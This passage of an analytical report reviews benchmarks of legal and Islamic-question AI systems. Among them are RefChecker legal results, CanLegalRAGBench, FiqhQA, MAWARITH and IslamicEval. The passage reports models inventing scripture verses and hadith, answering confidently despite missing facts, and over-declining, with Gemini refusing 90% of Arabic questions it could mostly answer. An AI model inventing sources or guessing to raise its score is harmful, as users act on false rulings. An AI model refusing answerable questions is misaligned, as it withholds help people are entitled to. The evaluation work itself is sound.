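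*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives an example in which a system could cite a real rule that does not apply. Someone who has lost a US federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether she has 30 days to appeal. A system could cite the rule that sets 30 days for ordinary civil cases, and a check of whether the cited rule supports the answer could pass it. The limit is 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so she might give up an appeal she still had time to file.

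RefChecker also makes mistakes, especially in identifying contradictions. The legal expert labelled 838 claims by hand and found that seven on the GDPR and 24 on the civil code were contradicted. The published accuracy figures imply that RefChecker caught one of the seven and wrongly flagged about 37 other claims, and caught eight of the 24 and wrongly flagged about 25 others. The August analysis includes a strict rate that counts only contradicted claims, but it deserves little weight. For four of the eight systems, more civil code answers contained a contradicted claim than contained any unsupported claim, which is impossible if both rates use the same labels.

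RefChecker is better at recognising support, though the expert judged that about 15% of the GDPR claims it labelled as entailed were not. For the main rate, a claim counts as supported if it matches the reference answer or any one of ten passages. Each comparison is another chance for a wrong match, so the rates below are probably too low.

### Errors per claim and per answer

The table shows the average number of claims per answer, the share of claims that were unsupported, and the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim.

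| System | GDPR: claims per answer | GDPR: unsupported claims | GDPR: answers affected | Civil code: claims per answer | Civil code: unsupported claims | Civil code: answers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword + Llama | 10.6 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 6.1 | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| Keyword + Mixtral | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% | 6.4 | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| Keyword + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 6.9 | 4.1% | 15.5% |
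| Keyword + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 7.5 | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| E5 + Llama | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 5.7 | 11.2% | 32.1% |
| E5 + Mixtral | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.0 | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 4.3 | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 6.2 | 4.9% | 22.0% |

Das and colleagues consider GPT-5 with keyword search the most robust system. It still included an unsupported claim in one in five GDPR answers and one in twelve civil code answers. The worst systems did so in nearly half of their answers.

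A low rate per claim can produce a high rate per answer because an answer contains many claims. If each claim has the same probability p of being unsupported, independently of the others, then an answer with n claims contains at least one unsupported claim with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the GDPR, p is 0.015 and n is about 18:

1 − 0.985¹⁸ ≈ 0.24

If errors were independent, they would therefore affect about 24% of answers, but the observed share was 20.1%, partly because errors cluster. All 51 unsupported claims were in 30 of the 149 answers, and half of those 30 contained more than one. Errors cluster much more strongly for Llama with keyword search on the civil code. At its error rate of 17.9% per claim, with about six claims per answer, independent errors would affect 70% of answers, but the observed share was 45.8%. Presumably, when the search misses the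 right article, most of the answer is wrong.

The share of answers with an unsupported claim depends on answer length as well as accuracy. GPT-4 with E5 made unsupported claims at twice the rate, but its answers were less than half as long, so the same share of its GDPR answers (20.1%) contained one. An operator could lower this share just by shortening answers, but the shorter answers might leave out an exception the user needs.

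Neither rate reflects how much an error matters. An unsupported remark about the history of the statute counts the same as an unsupported deadline. The tenant with the lost deposit will act on one or two sentences, such as those about whether her landlord may keep the money and how long she has to object.

### A second set of questions

A legal expert wrote 142 further questions, 71 on each law, to check whether the results hold beyond ClaimRAG-LAW. Das and colleagues tested the six systems without Mixtral. The table shows the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim.

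| System | GDPR: benchmark | GDPR: expert's questions | Civil code: benchmark | Civil code: expert's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword + Llama | 29.5% | 42.3% | 45.8% | 40.8% |
| Keyword + GPT-4 | 30.9% | 18.3% | 15.5% | 9.9% |
| Keyword + GPT-5 | 20.1% | 22.5% | 8.3% | 33.8% |
| E5 + Llama | 48.3% | 25.4% | 32.1% | 33.8% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 20.1% | 4.2% | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 36.2% | 18.3% | 22.0% | 25.4% |

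Das and colleagues conclude that the main trends carry over to the second set, and Llama remains the weakest model overall, but the order at the top changes. GPT-5 with keyword search, the best system on the benchmark, made errors in a third of its civil code answers, while GPT-4 with E5 was clearly best on both laws. The exact figures are uncertain because each law had only 71 questions, so 4.2% is three answers. But GPT-5's fourfold rise in error rate on the civil code is too large to dismiss as chance, and an operator who had picked the best system from the first table would not have had the best one for the second set.

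On the GDPR, the rate per claim for GPT-5 with keyword search rose from 1.5% to 7.2%. Its rate per answer rose only from 20.1% to 22.5%, but its answers also shrank from about 18 claims to about five, so the per-answer rates alone don't show the increase per claim.

### Types of question and user

Of the benchmark's 317 questions, 268 are general research questions, which ask for an explanation of a rule or its conditions. Another 33 ask for a specific fact, 13 contain a false premise, and three depend on a date or jurisdiction. Three are too few to analyse, so the benchmark cannot measure confusion between old and new rules, which DeepKnown's filters are meant to prevent.

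One question is based on the false premise that the GDPR requires organisations to submit their assessments to a public registry. Many systems answered as if this were true. Mixtral with keyword search made an unsupported claim in each of its five answers to false-premise questions on the civil code. GPT-5 with keyword search made none in its 13 answers to false-premise questions across both laws.

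The expert's set is a better test because it has far more of these questions: 26 on the GDPR and, judging by the published percentages, 31 on the civil code. GPT-5 with keyword search made an unsupported claim in about 32% of its answers to them (18 of 57). At that rate, it would have had less than a 1% chance of answering the first 13 questions without an error, so the expert probably wrote harder false premises than GPT-4 did.

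All six systems had a higher error rate on the expert's false-premise questions than on the general ones for the GDPR, and four of the six did for the civil code. False premises do not explain why GPT-5 with keyword search did so much worse on the expert's civil code questions, because its error rate on the general ones was almost as high (30.8%, against 32.3%).

The benchmark also assigns each question to a type of user, with 156 for legal experts, 106 for public officials and 55 for citizens. Das and colleagues conclude that questions from non-experts are particularly challenging. Their figures support this mainly for the two open models with keyword search on the civil code. Llama, for example, made errors in 80.0% of answers to citizens and 26.2% of answers to legal experts. On the same test with the same search, GPT-5 made errors in only 2.9% of answers to citizens, compared with 11.7%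 for experts. On the GDPR, seven of the eight systems did best on citizens' questions.

This result is less reassuring for citizens than it looks, because GPT-4 wrote the questions meant to represent theirs. One is a simple factual question about the "minimum age at which a child's consent is considered valid" under the GDPR. It uses nearly the wording of the law, which a tenant would not do when describing a problem with her deposit.

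### Search errors and writing errors

Better search did not always reduce errors. On the GDPR, keyword search found support for 82% to 86% of the claims in the reference answers, while E5 found support for about 66%. Llama and GPT-5 made errors in fewer answers with keyword search than with E5, but GPT-4 made errors in more (30.9%, compared with 20.1%). GPT-4's error rate per claim was almost the same with both, but its answers were twice as long with keyword search, so each had more chances to contain an unsupported claim.

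The civil code results are harder to interpret because the measured success of keyword search varied with the model writing the answer, when it should find the same passages for every model. It was about 65% in the runs with Llama and Mixtral and about 91% in the runs with GPT-4 and GPT-5. The runs probably did not use identical passages, so the poor results of Llama and Mixtral, the two open models, may partly reflect the passages they were given.

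Butler and Butler (2026) designed *Legal RAG Bench* to separate the two causes. They divided a handbook on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria into 4,876 passages and wrote 100 difficult questions, each tied to one passage. They tested every combination of three search models and two writing models. GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer was correct and whether the retrieved passages supported it.

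| Search model | Right passage found | Correct answers: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct answers: GPT-5.2 | Grounded answers: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grounded answers: GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 95% | 93% | 95% | 97% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 77% | 76% | 96% | 87% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 75% | 73% | 92% | 82% |

Changing the search model shifted the share of correct answers by up to 20 percentage points, while changing the model that wrote the answers shifted it by only one or two. Poor search also seems to cause some hallucinations. GPT-5.2 gave grounded answers 97% of the time with the best search but 82% with the weakest, presumably because it used its memory to fill gaps in the retrieved passages. Butler and Butler conclude that search quality limits how well many legal systems can perform.

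They have a commercial interest in that conclusion, since they founded Isaacus, the company that makes Kanon 2. They also worded the questions to share as few words as possible with the passages, which is a hard test of search in particular. And both writing models were among the strongest available, so exchanging one for the other could hardly make much difference. In the tests by Das and colleagues, where the models ranged from Llama to GPT-5, the choice of model mattered a great deal. (Franzone, Noël and Wang (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, describe a related benchmark, LegalRewardBench, for answers written from insufficient passages.)

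In *CanLegalRAGBench*, Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) tried to eliminate search failure. Their 532 questions about Canadian case law imitate what lawyers and members of the public might ask. A language model wrote the questions from real court decisions, and law students and a paralegal found the relevant cases and approved the answers. Three models then answered each question twice, once using whatever the full search returned and once using passages only from the cases the annotators had selected.

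Even with the right cases, the models made many unsupported claims. The share fell only from 23–29% to 20–25%. Agreement with the experts' answers improved much more, from 42–49% of claims to 58–63%. Search therefore had a large effect on what the answers contained, but most of the unsupported claims seem to come from the writing. (A search still chose the passages within each case, so it may have caused some of the remaining errors.)

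These rates are too high. Zhao and colleagues examined 25 of the flagged claims in each condition and found that many were harmless introductions or summaries that the judging model had marked as unsupported. About 58% of the sampled claims were real hallucinations when the answers were written from the right cases, and about 40% when they were written from the full search. They estimate that the true rate is between 8% and 29% of claims.

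Some of the errors would be hard for anyone but a lawyer to notice. One answer presented a minority opinion of the Supreme Court as binding law. Another changed "shall not" to "may not", and a third attributed a British Columbia decision to the courts of Yukon, apparently because the user lived there. The experts spent more than an hour per question on average judging the documents the systems had retrieved, which was longer than the original research took.

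The Canadian results also show that a ranking of search methods carries over poorly from one collection to another. Keyword search, which did well on the GDPR, put only 19% of the relevant cases among its first ten results, while the best method reached 46%. Questions that GPT-4 had written from the GDPR's text probably shared many of its words, which helps keyword search. In plain searches with the largest passages, Kanon 2 found 35% of the relevant cases and Gemini Embedding 001 found 41%, although Kanon 2 had easily beaten Gemini on Victorian criminal law.

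One failed search concerned a person whose former partner kept entering the house, even after the police had come. Two of the systems retrieved a murder case in which the police had entered the accused's trailer without permission. Both situations involve the police and entry into a home, but the legal issues are different. These measures somewhat understate performance, because a question may have many relevant cases and the systems got no credit for good ones that the annotators had not listed.

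### Missing facts, follow-up questions and newer models

In all of these tests, the system answers a single question. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) simulated longer conversations, 250 of which began with a legal question and 700 with a question from medicine, research or programming. Hallucination rates rose in later turns because the models built on their earlier mistakes. Even the best set-up, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a rate of about 30% across the four fields. This rate is not comparable with those above because the model searched the open web rather than a verified collection, but a system with a verified collection could compound its errors in the same way.

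The models in the benchmarks are also ageing. The newest in the August analysis is GPT-5, and the answers in CanLegalRAGBench come from Gemini 2.5 Flash and two small open models. Current models may well write fewer unsupported claims from the same passages. But *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and found that they still have trouble when the user leaves out an important fact.

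Zhang and colleagues had 16 students read about real Chinese civil disputes, then describe them from memory as if asking for legal help. Students without legal training mentioned 68.1% of the facts that mattered, and law students mentioned 86.6%. In a separate trial, three advanced models received consultations that left out essential facts. Their answers pointed out that something was missing only 4% to 7% of the time, and predicted the verdict anyway in more than a third of cases.

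The main test used a complete and an incomplete version of each of 432 cases. The models had to predict whether the court had upheld, partly upheld or dismissed each of the plaintiff's claims. The score measures agreement with the court, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.646 with all the facts and 0.431 with some missing. When it could question a simulated user for up to three rounds, its score rose to 0.518. In a variant where its questions did not bring out the missing facts, it scored 0.386, which was lower than when it asked no questions.

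The simulated user in the main test cooperated fully, but real clients often don't. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models with clients who had different temperaments and their own, sometimes mistaken, views of the case. The best model, GPT-5.5, collected 84% of the relevant facts but scored only 0.58 out of 1 for asking the follow-up questions that lawyers considered necessary. Models often accepted the client's view of the case without testing it, and they did worse with clients who were deferential or reluctant to talk.

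## Benchmark tests of religious answers

A legal benchmark can take its reference answers from a statute, but where religious scholars disagree, whoever writes a benchmark must decide which answers count as correct. The benchmarks below all concern Islam, and where they test points of law they mostly follow Sunni scholars. Their scores don't indicate how well a chatbot would answer questions about Catholic annulment, kosher food, or even Shia inheritance rules, some of which differ from Sunni ones.

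### Multiple choice and full solutions

Researchers like multiple-choice questions because a program can mark them. *QIAS 2025* (Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams' systems answered 1,000 questions on Islamic inheritance, each with six options. The best system got 97.2% right. On a second test, of general Islamic knowledge drawn from 25 classical books, the best score was 93.7%.

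Blind guessing would score only 17%, but a system can do much better by using partial knowledge to eliminate options. In one sample question, a man leaves a wife, two daughters, a full brother and 12,000 dirhams. Using only the rule that a wife takes one-eighth when there are children, a system can rule out the three options that do not give her 1,500 dirhams. It can rule out a fourth because the shares add up to 12,500, more than the estate. Guessing between the remaining two gives it a 50% chance of the full mark, even without the rules for what daughters or brothers inherit. A family asking the same question would not provide a list of options, so the system could not rely on elimination.

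Practice with the test's format probably helps too. The winning system was Qwen3-4B, a very small model that its team had trained further on inheritance texts and on questions like those in the test. It beat a combination of OpenAI's o3 and two Gemini models, which scored 92.7%.

Models can also choose the right answer for bad reasons. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025) gave seven models 1,000 of the competition's inheritance questions and asked them to justify their choices. Accuracy was 93.4% for o3, 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 and 74.0% for GPT-4.5, while the four open models stayed below 50%. Experts read justifications for questions the open models got wrong and often found invented scripture. Llama 3, for example, supported one answer by citing the chapter and verse number of a verse that does not exist. Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues (2026) report in *MAWARITH*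 that models also gave incorrect or legally invalid reasoning for answers they got right.

MAWARITH replaces the options with full solutions. It contains 12,500 inheritance cases in Arabic, 500 of them for testing. An online calculator worked out the shares, and experts in Islamic studies added the reasoning. A system has to say who inherits and who is excluded, give each heir's initial fraction, decide whether the shares need adjusting, and calculate the final division. Its score for a case is

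0.3 × heirs + 0.3 × initial shares + 0.1 × adjustment + 0.3 × final shares

where each part runs from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.901, and five open models scored between 0.33 and 0.44.

Gemini's score is close to the 90.6% that a preview version of the same model earned on multiple choice, but the new score includes credit for partly correct solutions. Gemini listed all the heirs correctly in only about 78% of cases, so it fully solved at most that share. The difference is much larger for Llama. Llama 3 answered 48.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, whereas the later Llama 3.3 listed the heirs correctly in 74 of the 500 written cases, or 15%. Because the questions differ, these gaps only roughly measure how much multiple choice overstates a system's ability.

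The written test has its own weakness, because it accepts any share within 0.1 of the right one. In the earlier example of a husband and two full sisters, a model that failed to reduce the shares would answer 1/2 and 2/3 instead of 3/7 and 4/7. These are off by 0.071 and 0.095, so both pass. The model would lose only the 0.1 for the adjustment and score 0.9, even though its shares add up to a sixth more than the estate. Only 39 of the 500 test cases need this reduction, so the flaw cannot inflate the average much, but a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that nine out of ten divisions were correct.

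Sixteen teams used these cases in the competition's next edition. Bouchekif, Eltanbouly and colleagues (2026), in *QIAS 2026*, report a best score of 0.935, from a system that retrieved similar solved cases for the model Qwen-9B. Second, with 0.931, was a system that used a language model only to extract the heirs and fixed rules for everything else. Since a calculator produced the reference answers, most of that system's lost marks probably come from misreading the question. GPT-5.4 Thinking, given only instructions, scored 0.84, below the much older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the two had different prompts, which may matter a good deal in a test that demands a strict output format. The format might also explain why Fanar-Sadiq, which has its own inheritance calculator, scored only 0.368 in the MAWARITH tests.

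### Short written answers

IslamicFaithQA covers more of Islam and requires short answers in the system's own words. For *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*, Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues (2026) took questions from existing collections, including QIAS, and kept only the hardest where the collection marked difficulty. GPT-4.1 rewrote them as 3,810 questions in Arabic and English, each with a single short reference answer, and then graded the systems' replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The work comes largely from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, which also develops the Fanar models tested.

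The researchers tried two kinds of retrieval over the Qur'an's 6,236 verses. In simple retrieval, the software finds the five verses closest in meaning to the question and gives them to the model. In the other kind, which they call agentic, the model can search the whole Qur'an or a single chapter, read a particular verse and look up facts about a chapter before it answers. Qwen3-4B was asked when the time for the dawn prayer begins. With simple retrieval, it identified dawn with sunrise, which is when the time for that prayer ends. With agentic retrieval, it correctly answered "true dawn" and cited verse 2:187.

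The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the two languages. From the first Qwen3-4B row down to the single search, each setup builds on the one before it.

| Set-up | Qwen3-4B | Fanar-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 21.85% | 48.65% |
| Further training on Islamic texts | 30.55% | not done |
| Training with rewards for good answers | 30.83% | not done |
| One search | 38.85% | 51.50% |
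| Repeated searches | 48.90% | 57.30% |

Training accounts for about nine points of the 17-point rise from 21.85% to 38.85%, and the single search accounts for about eight. Two other small models that had the same training, ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B, gained only one and three points respectively from a single search. Fanar-2-27B gives a cleaner measure of the effect of search because it was not retrained. It gained about three points from one search and another six from repeated searches, reaching the best result in the study. Most of that improvement was in English, where its score rose from 46.9% to 60.2%, compared with a rise from 50.4% to 54.4% in Arabic.

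Even in the best result, fewer than six in ten questions were answered correctly. However, the models were small, and stronger ones have more built-in knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro scored 56.6% on this benchmark from memory in the Fanar-Sadiq tests described earlier.

### A collection that does not fit the questions

Searching the Qur'an is an odd way to answer these questions. Inheritance makes up 26.4% of them and jurisprudence 17.4%, while only 9.4% are about the Qur'an itself. A search can help with the main inheritance fractions, which are set out in a few verses. But the Qur'an does not settle how a grandfather shares with the deceased's brothers, and it contains few of the details of the Prophet's life that another 11.4% of the questions cover. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that questions which depend on hadith, legal works or scholarly consensus may be at a disadvantage.

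When the collection cannot support an answer, a correct reply has to come from the model's memory, whatever verse it cites. The benchmark would not detect this, because its judge receives the question, the reference answer and the system's reply, and checks only whether the two answers agree. A reply with the right ruling and an irrelevant verse can therefore count as correct. Repeated searches improved accuracy, though some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning step they give the model. Results by topic would help to separate this effect from that of the searches themselves, but the researchers published only overall scores.

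GPT-4.1, the judge, agreed with human graders on 79% of a sample of 200 answers. If it makes similar mistakes with every system, the ranking should still hold, but disagreement on about one in five answers makes the scores uncertain. Some of its mistakes may come from the narrow reference answers. For example, one question asks for the main objective of training oneself to love doing good, and the reference answer is true happiness, through inner peace and fulfilment. A model answered that the aim was to make good deeds a habit, improve one's character, earn rewards and contribute to society. The judge marked this incorrect, though many imams would presumably have accepted it.

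Human checks on the questions were also limited. The annotators were bilingual graduates. Under the published guidelines, their job was to rate each question's difficulty and topic, not to confirm that the reference answer was religiously sound.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

A false ruling and an "I don't know" have the same effect on a score that counts only correct answers. For models without retrieval, Bhatia and colleagues also published how often the models answered incorrectly and how often they did not attempt an answer. The table shows these rates averaged over Arabic and English, along with the share of attempted answers that were correct.

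| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar-2-27B | 48% | 26% | 26% | 65% |
| ALLaM-7B | 38% | 58% | 4% | 39% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22% | 45% | 33% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 61% | 20% | 24% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15% | 8% | 77% | 64% |

ALLaM-7B ranks second by correct answers and Qwen3-14B ranks last, but ALLaM-7B answers 58% of the questions wrongly, compared with 8% for Qwen3-14B. Which model is better depends on what users do when they get no answer. If they then ask an imam, Qwen3-14B is much safer because it often gives no answer where ALLaM-7B gives a wrong one.

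"Not attempted" covers abstentions, vague replies that neither contain nor contradict the reference answer, and possibly replies that broke off before reaching an answer. Every question has a reference answer, so a system never earns credit for declining. The researchers did not publish this breakdown for the systems with retrieval, so their higher scores could reflect fewer wrong answers, fewer missing answers or both.

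### Questions by school of law

*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) introduces FiqhQA, a benchmark that names a school of Islamic law in each question. It takes 120 questions from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, which sets out the positions of the four Sunni schools. Most concern worship, such as prayer, fasting and pilgrimage, and some concern marriage and divorce. Each question has an answer for every school in both Arabic and English, which makes 960 question-answer pairs. One asks whether Muslims should hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Hanafi and Maliki schools hold that the law does not prescribe it, while the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools hold that it does, so a model that gave the same answer for every school would be wrong for two of them.

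The six models date from 2024 and early 2025 and answered without retrieval. GPT-4o graded each answer as fully correct, partly correct or wrong.

| Model | English: correct | English: partly | English: wrong | Arabic: correct | Arabic: partly | Arabic: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 38% | 17% | 28% | 53% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 44% | 16% | 26% | 51% | 23% |
| Fanar (9B) | 37% | 38% | 26% | 28% | 48% | 24% |
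| Gemma 2 (9B) | 24% | 39% | 38% | 6% | 36% | 58% |
| ALLaM (7B) | 24% | 36% | 40% | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Aya Expanse (8B) | 15% | 46% | 39% | 7% | 47% | 47% |

Every model gave fewer fully correct answers in Arabic, although the encyclopedia is in Arabic and the English questions are translations. Atif and colleagues attribute this to the predominance of English in training data. Gemma's drop is clearly serious, since its wrong answers rose from 38% to 58%. GPT-4o's wrong answers rose by only two percentage points, and nearly all of its drop was from "correct" to "partly correct". The judge could grade a correct answer "partly correct" if it added relevant but unrequested details. In Arabic, the judge also agreed less closely with human graders, and the human graders agreed less closely with each other. Some of GPT-4o's drop may therefore come from longer answers or uneven grading.

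GPT-4o wrote the questions from the encyclopedia, answered them and graded the answers, so the grading could favour its own phrasing. But native Arabic speakers checked the questions, and GPT-4o agreed with the human graders nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

Accuracy also varied by school. In English, GPT-4o was fully correct on 56% of Hanafi questions, 49% of Hanbali, 41% of Shafi'i and 37% of Maliki ones. The researchers suspect that the web holds more Hanafi material. They describe the gap as particular to GPT-4o, but Gemini's scores range almost as widely, from 34% for Maliki to 50% for Hanafi. The Hanafi reference answers may also be more accurate, because the team knew that school best and corrected several entries where they noticed mistakes. In either case, an average over the four schools is not a reliable guide to accuracy on Maliki questions.

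### Accuracy and the willingness to decline

In a second experiment, Atif and colleagues told the three best models to say "I don't know" at the slightest doubt. In the basic prompt, they warned the model that it would go to jail if it answered despite doubt. In a strict version, they added that the person asking would be imprisoned and fined for the model's mistakes. The models answered 12 questions for each school in each language, so every percentage below is based on 48 answers and is approximate.

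With the basic prompt in English, GPT-4o, the most accurate model in the main test, never declined to answer, and about 45% of its answers were wrong. Gemini declined about 20% of the questions and Fanar 25%, but both answered 40% or more incorrectly. In Arabic, Gemini declined about 90% and made almost no errors. With the strict prompt, GPT-4o declined 38% of the Arabic questions and answered another 30% incorrectly.

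GPT-4o could be best at answering and poor at declining because declining well takes more than the knowledge needed for accurate answers. The model must also detect which of its answers are doubtful and withhold them, but its developer's training may have encouraged it to be helpful every time.

Gemini must also have withheld a fair number of useful answers when it declined 90% of the Arabic questions, because in the main test it answered 26% of them fully correctly and another 51% partly. It declined far more often in Arabic than in English, and this gap was much larger than the difference in its accuracy between the two languages. Fanar's refusals are even harder to explain as a response to gaps in its knowledge. Under the strict prompt it declined 84% of the Arabic questions but only 4% of the English ones, which was fewer than under the milder prompt. An operator who relies on such an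 instruction would need to test it separately in every language the service offers.

### Misquoted verses and hadith

*IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025) tests whether quotations are genuine and does not assess rulings. The organisers put 251 questions to six models and told them to cite the Qur'an and hadith. Experts in Islamic studies marked every quotation as correct or incorrect against the text of the Qur'an and the six main Sunni hadith collections.

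| Model | Verses quoted | Correct | Hadith quoted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 1,104 | 84.1% | 654 | 59.3% |
| Gemma 2, retrained by the Fanar team | 548 | 65.3% | 372 | 38.2% |
| The same model with retrieval | 1,634 | 82.0% | 467 | 63.2% |
| Jais-13B | 151 | 41.7% | 83 | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 379 | 6.9% | 55 | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 797 | 4.8% | 564 | 0.5% |

Llama produced 564 supposed sayings of the Prophet (hadith), and about three were accurate. The standard is strict, since a wrong vowel mark can make a quotation incorrect, and larger models have long outperformed the small ones tested. But the tested models still produced quotations despite their low accuracy. Every model did worse on hadith than on the Qur'an, which is much shorter and has a standard text.

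Retrieval made the Gemma model's quotations considerably more accurate, but it also tripled the number of verses the model quoted. By these figures, the model misquoted about 190 verses without retrieval and about 294 with it, while its incorrect hadith fell from about 230 to 172. Counting both, a reader would have seen slightly more misquotations per answer with retrieval (1.9) than without (1.7), even though each quotation was more likely to be genuine.

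Research teams then built systems to catch the errors. The best system for finding quotations in an answer scored 90.1 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and falsely marked text. The best system for judging whether a quotation was accurate got 89.8% right, compared with 70% for assuming every quotation is correct. An operator could use such a checker to warn readers, though it would misjudge about one quotation in ten. In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin propose that a checker abstain when several models disagree about a quotation.

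Repairing the errors proved much harder. The best system restored the right text, or correctly reported that there was none, in 68.2% of cases. A program that declared every error beyond repair would have scored 67.5%, because about two-thirds of the false quotations had no genuine original close enough to restore. The close scores slightly understate the value of the real systems, which recovered some verses and hadith, while that program would recover none. Still, a tool that substitutes the nearest genuine text can correct a garbled verse but not an invented one. Mubarak and colleagues conclude that developers should prevent false quotations while the model is writing, for instance through retrieval.

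The first stage of the competition ignored verse numbers and the names of hadith narrators, which readers need to look up a passage. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a later competition, covers such details. Its organisers point out that an answer can be right on the main point and still contain a wrong verse number, quotation or attribution. Systems must first decide whether an answer contains an error, then pick the correct answer from six options, so part of the test is again multiple choice. For longer writing, *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025) proposes two AI agents that check theological accuracy, attribution and respectful tone.

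### Questions with several valid answers

Most of these benchmarks avoid disagreement between scholars. For QIAS 2025, experts reworded ambiguous questions until only one option could be right. Bhatia and colleagues chose questions with a single answer and left disputed ones to future work. IslamicEval tests whether a quotation is genuine, which scholars can look up, and not whether it supports a ruling. These choices make the scores more dependable, but they exclude many of the questions on which people most need advice, such as the car buyer's question about his loan.

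MAWARITH and QIAS 2026 include disputed cases but count only the majority opinion as correct. In the earlier example of a grandfather and one full brother, a system that followed the Hanafi school and gave the grandfather everything would lose marks for leaving out the brother and for getting the grandfather's share wrong, and would score at most 0.2 out of 1. An operator in a mainly Hanafi country such as Pakistan could choose the wrong system by relying on this score.

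FiqhQA handles disagreement best, because it keeps all four answers and names the school each time. The paper acknowledges that comparison is still difficult, since the schools use some terms differently. *Wajib*, for example, means obligatory in most schools, but the Hanafis distinguish it from a stricter kind of obligation, and the grading instructions do not take this into account. Naming the school also makes the test easier than many real questions, since people often ask what Islam says about a matter without mentioning a school, and some may not know which one they follow.

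None of these benchmarks tests whether a system would then notice the disagreement and explain it. Accepting any valid answer would not be enough, because a system could state one position on the absent funeral prayer as the rule for all Muslims and still get full marks. A better test would require the answer to report each main position and attribute it to the right schools. Researchers could build such a test from FiqhQA by asking its 120 questions without naming a school, then checking each reply against the four reference answers for that question.

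## Questions the collection cannot answer

Every verified collection has gaps, and users rarely know where those gaps are. A question may fall outside the collection's subject, as when someone asks a housing-law service about a parking fine. It may be on the subject but have no source, as when the operator never added the deposit rules of the tenant's state. Or the collection may cover only part of the question. For example, it could contain the statute that lets a landlord deduct the cost of damage, but nothing on whether a stain counts as damage or ordinary wear.

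### What a topic filter can catch

A common safeguard is to check the topic of a question before searching. *FARSIQA* (Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) describes a Persian system for questions about Islam in which a model first sorts each question into one of six categories. The system immediately refuses questions it classes as unethical or unrelated to Islam. The researchers wrote 100 questions that it should refuse, such as what the flag of Japan means. It refused 97 of them, while a plain retrieval system without the filter refused 57.

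FARSIQA's filter clearly works on off-topic questions, but it cannot detect a missing source because its only input is the question. It accepts any question tied to an Islamic person, book, place or event. One example in its instructions is a question about which field the writer of a book on Shia belief took his doctorate in. That question passes whether or not any of the collection's 1.7 million passages mentions the degree. Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli traced 28% of 122 poor answers to failed retrieval, which happened mostly because the collection lacked the information. Most of the collection's sources are Shia, so a Sunni user's question about the Hanafi ruling would pass the filter, but the collection might contain little on it.

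To detect a missing or partial source, a system has to compare the question with the passages it has found, as DeepKnown's evidence test does. In FARSIQA's check, a model lists the facts an answer needs and looks for each one in the passages. If any are missing, the system writes new queries and searches again, for up to three rounds. When asked where the author of a certain book was born, it found the author's name in the first round and his birthplace, Tus, in the second.

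This check is much weaker than the topic filter. Its verdicts matched a judging model's only 66% of the time. If the published precision (74.0%) and recall (62.6%) both refer to verdicts of "sufficient", as the paper's explanation of precision suggests, they imply that the check accepted about 29% of the sets of passages that the judging model considered insufficient. The 97% figure is therefore little evidence of how FARSIQA handles an Islamic question that its collection cannot answer.

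### A rule for when to answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and abstaining earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p)c on average. That is more than 0 only when

p > c / (1 + c)

If a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, c is 1 and the system should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With c = 3 the threshold is 75%, and with c = 9 it is 90%. The operator has to choose c by judging how much harm a mistake does. The tenant could lose her whole deposit because of a wrong answer about a deadline, but only a morning because of one about a court's opening hours.

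Most tests of language models in effect set c to 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess on them can only help the score. The tenth gave partial credit at best.

Two hypothetical models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing. On the other 40, the first abstains, while the second guesses and gets ten right. Ordinary grading gives the first model 60 points and the second 70. If each wrong answer loses c = 9 points, the first still scores 60, but the second scores 70 − 30 × 9 = −200. A developer who trains models to do well under ordinary grading will tend to produce the second kind.

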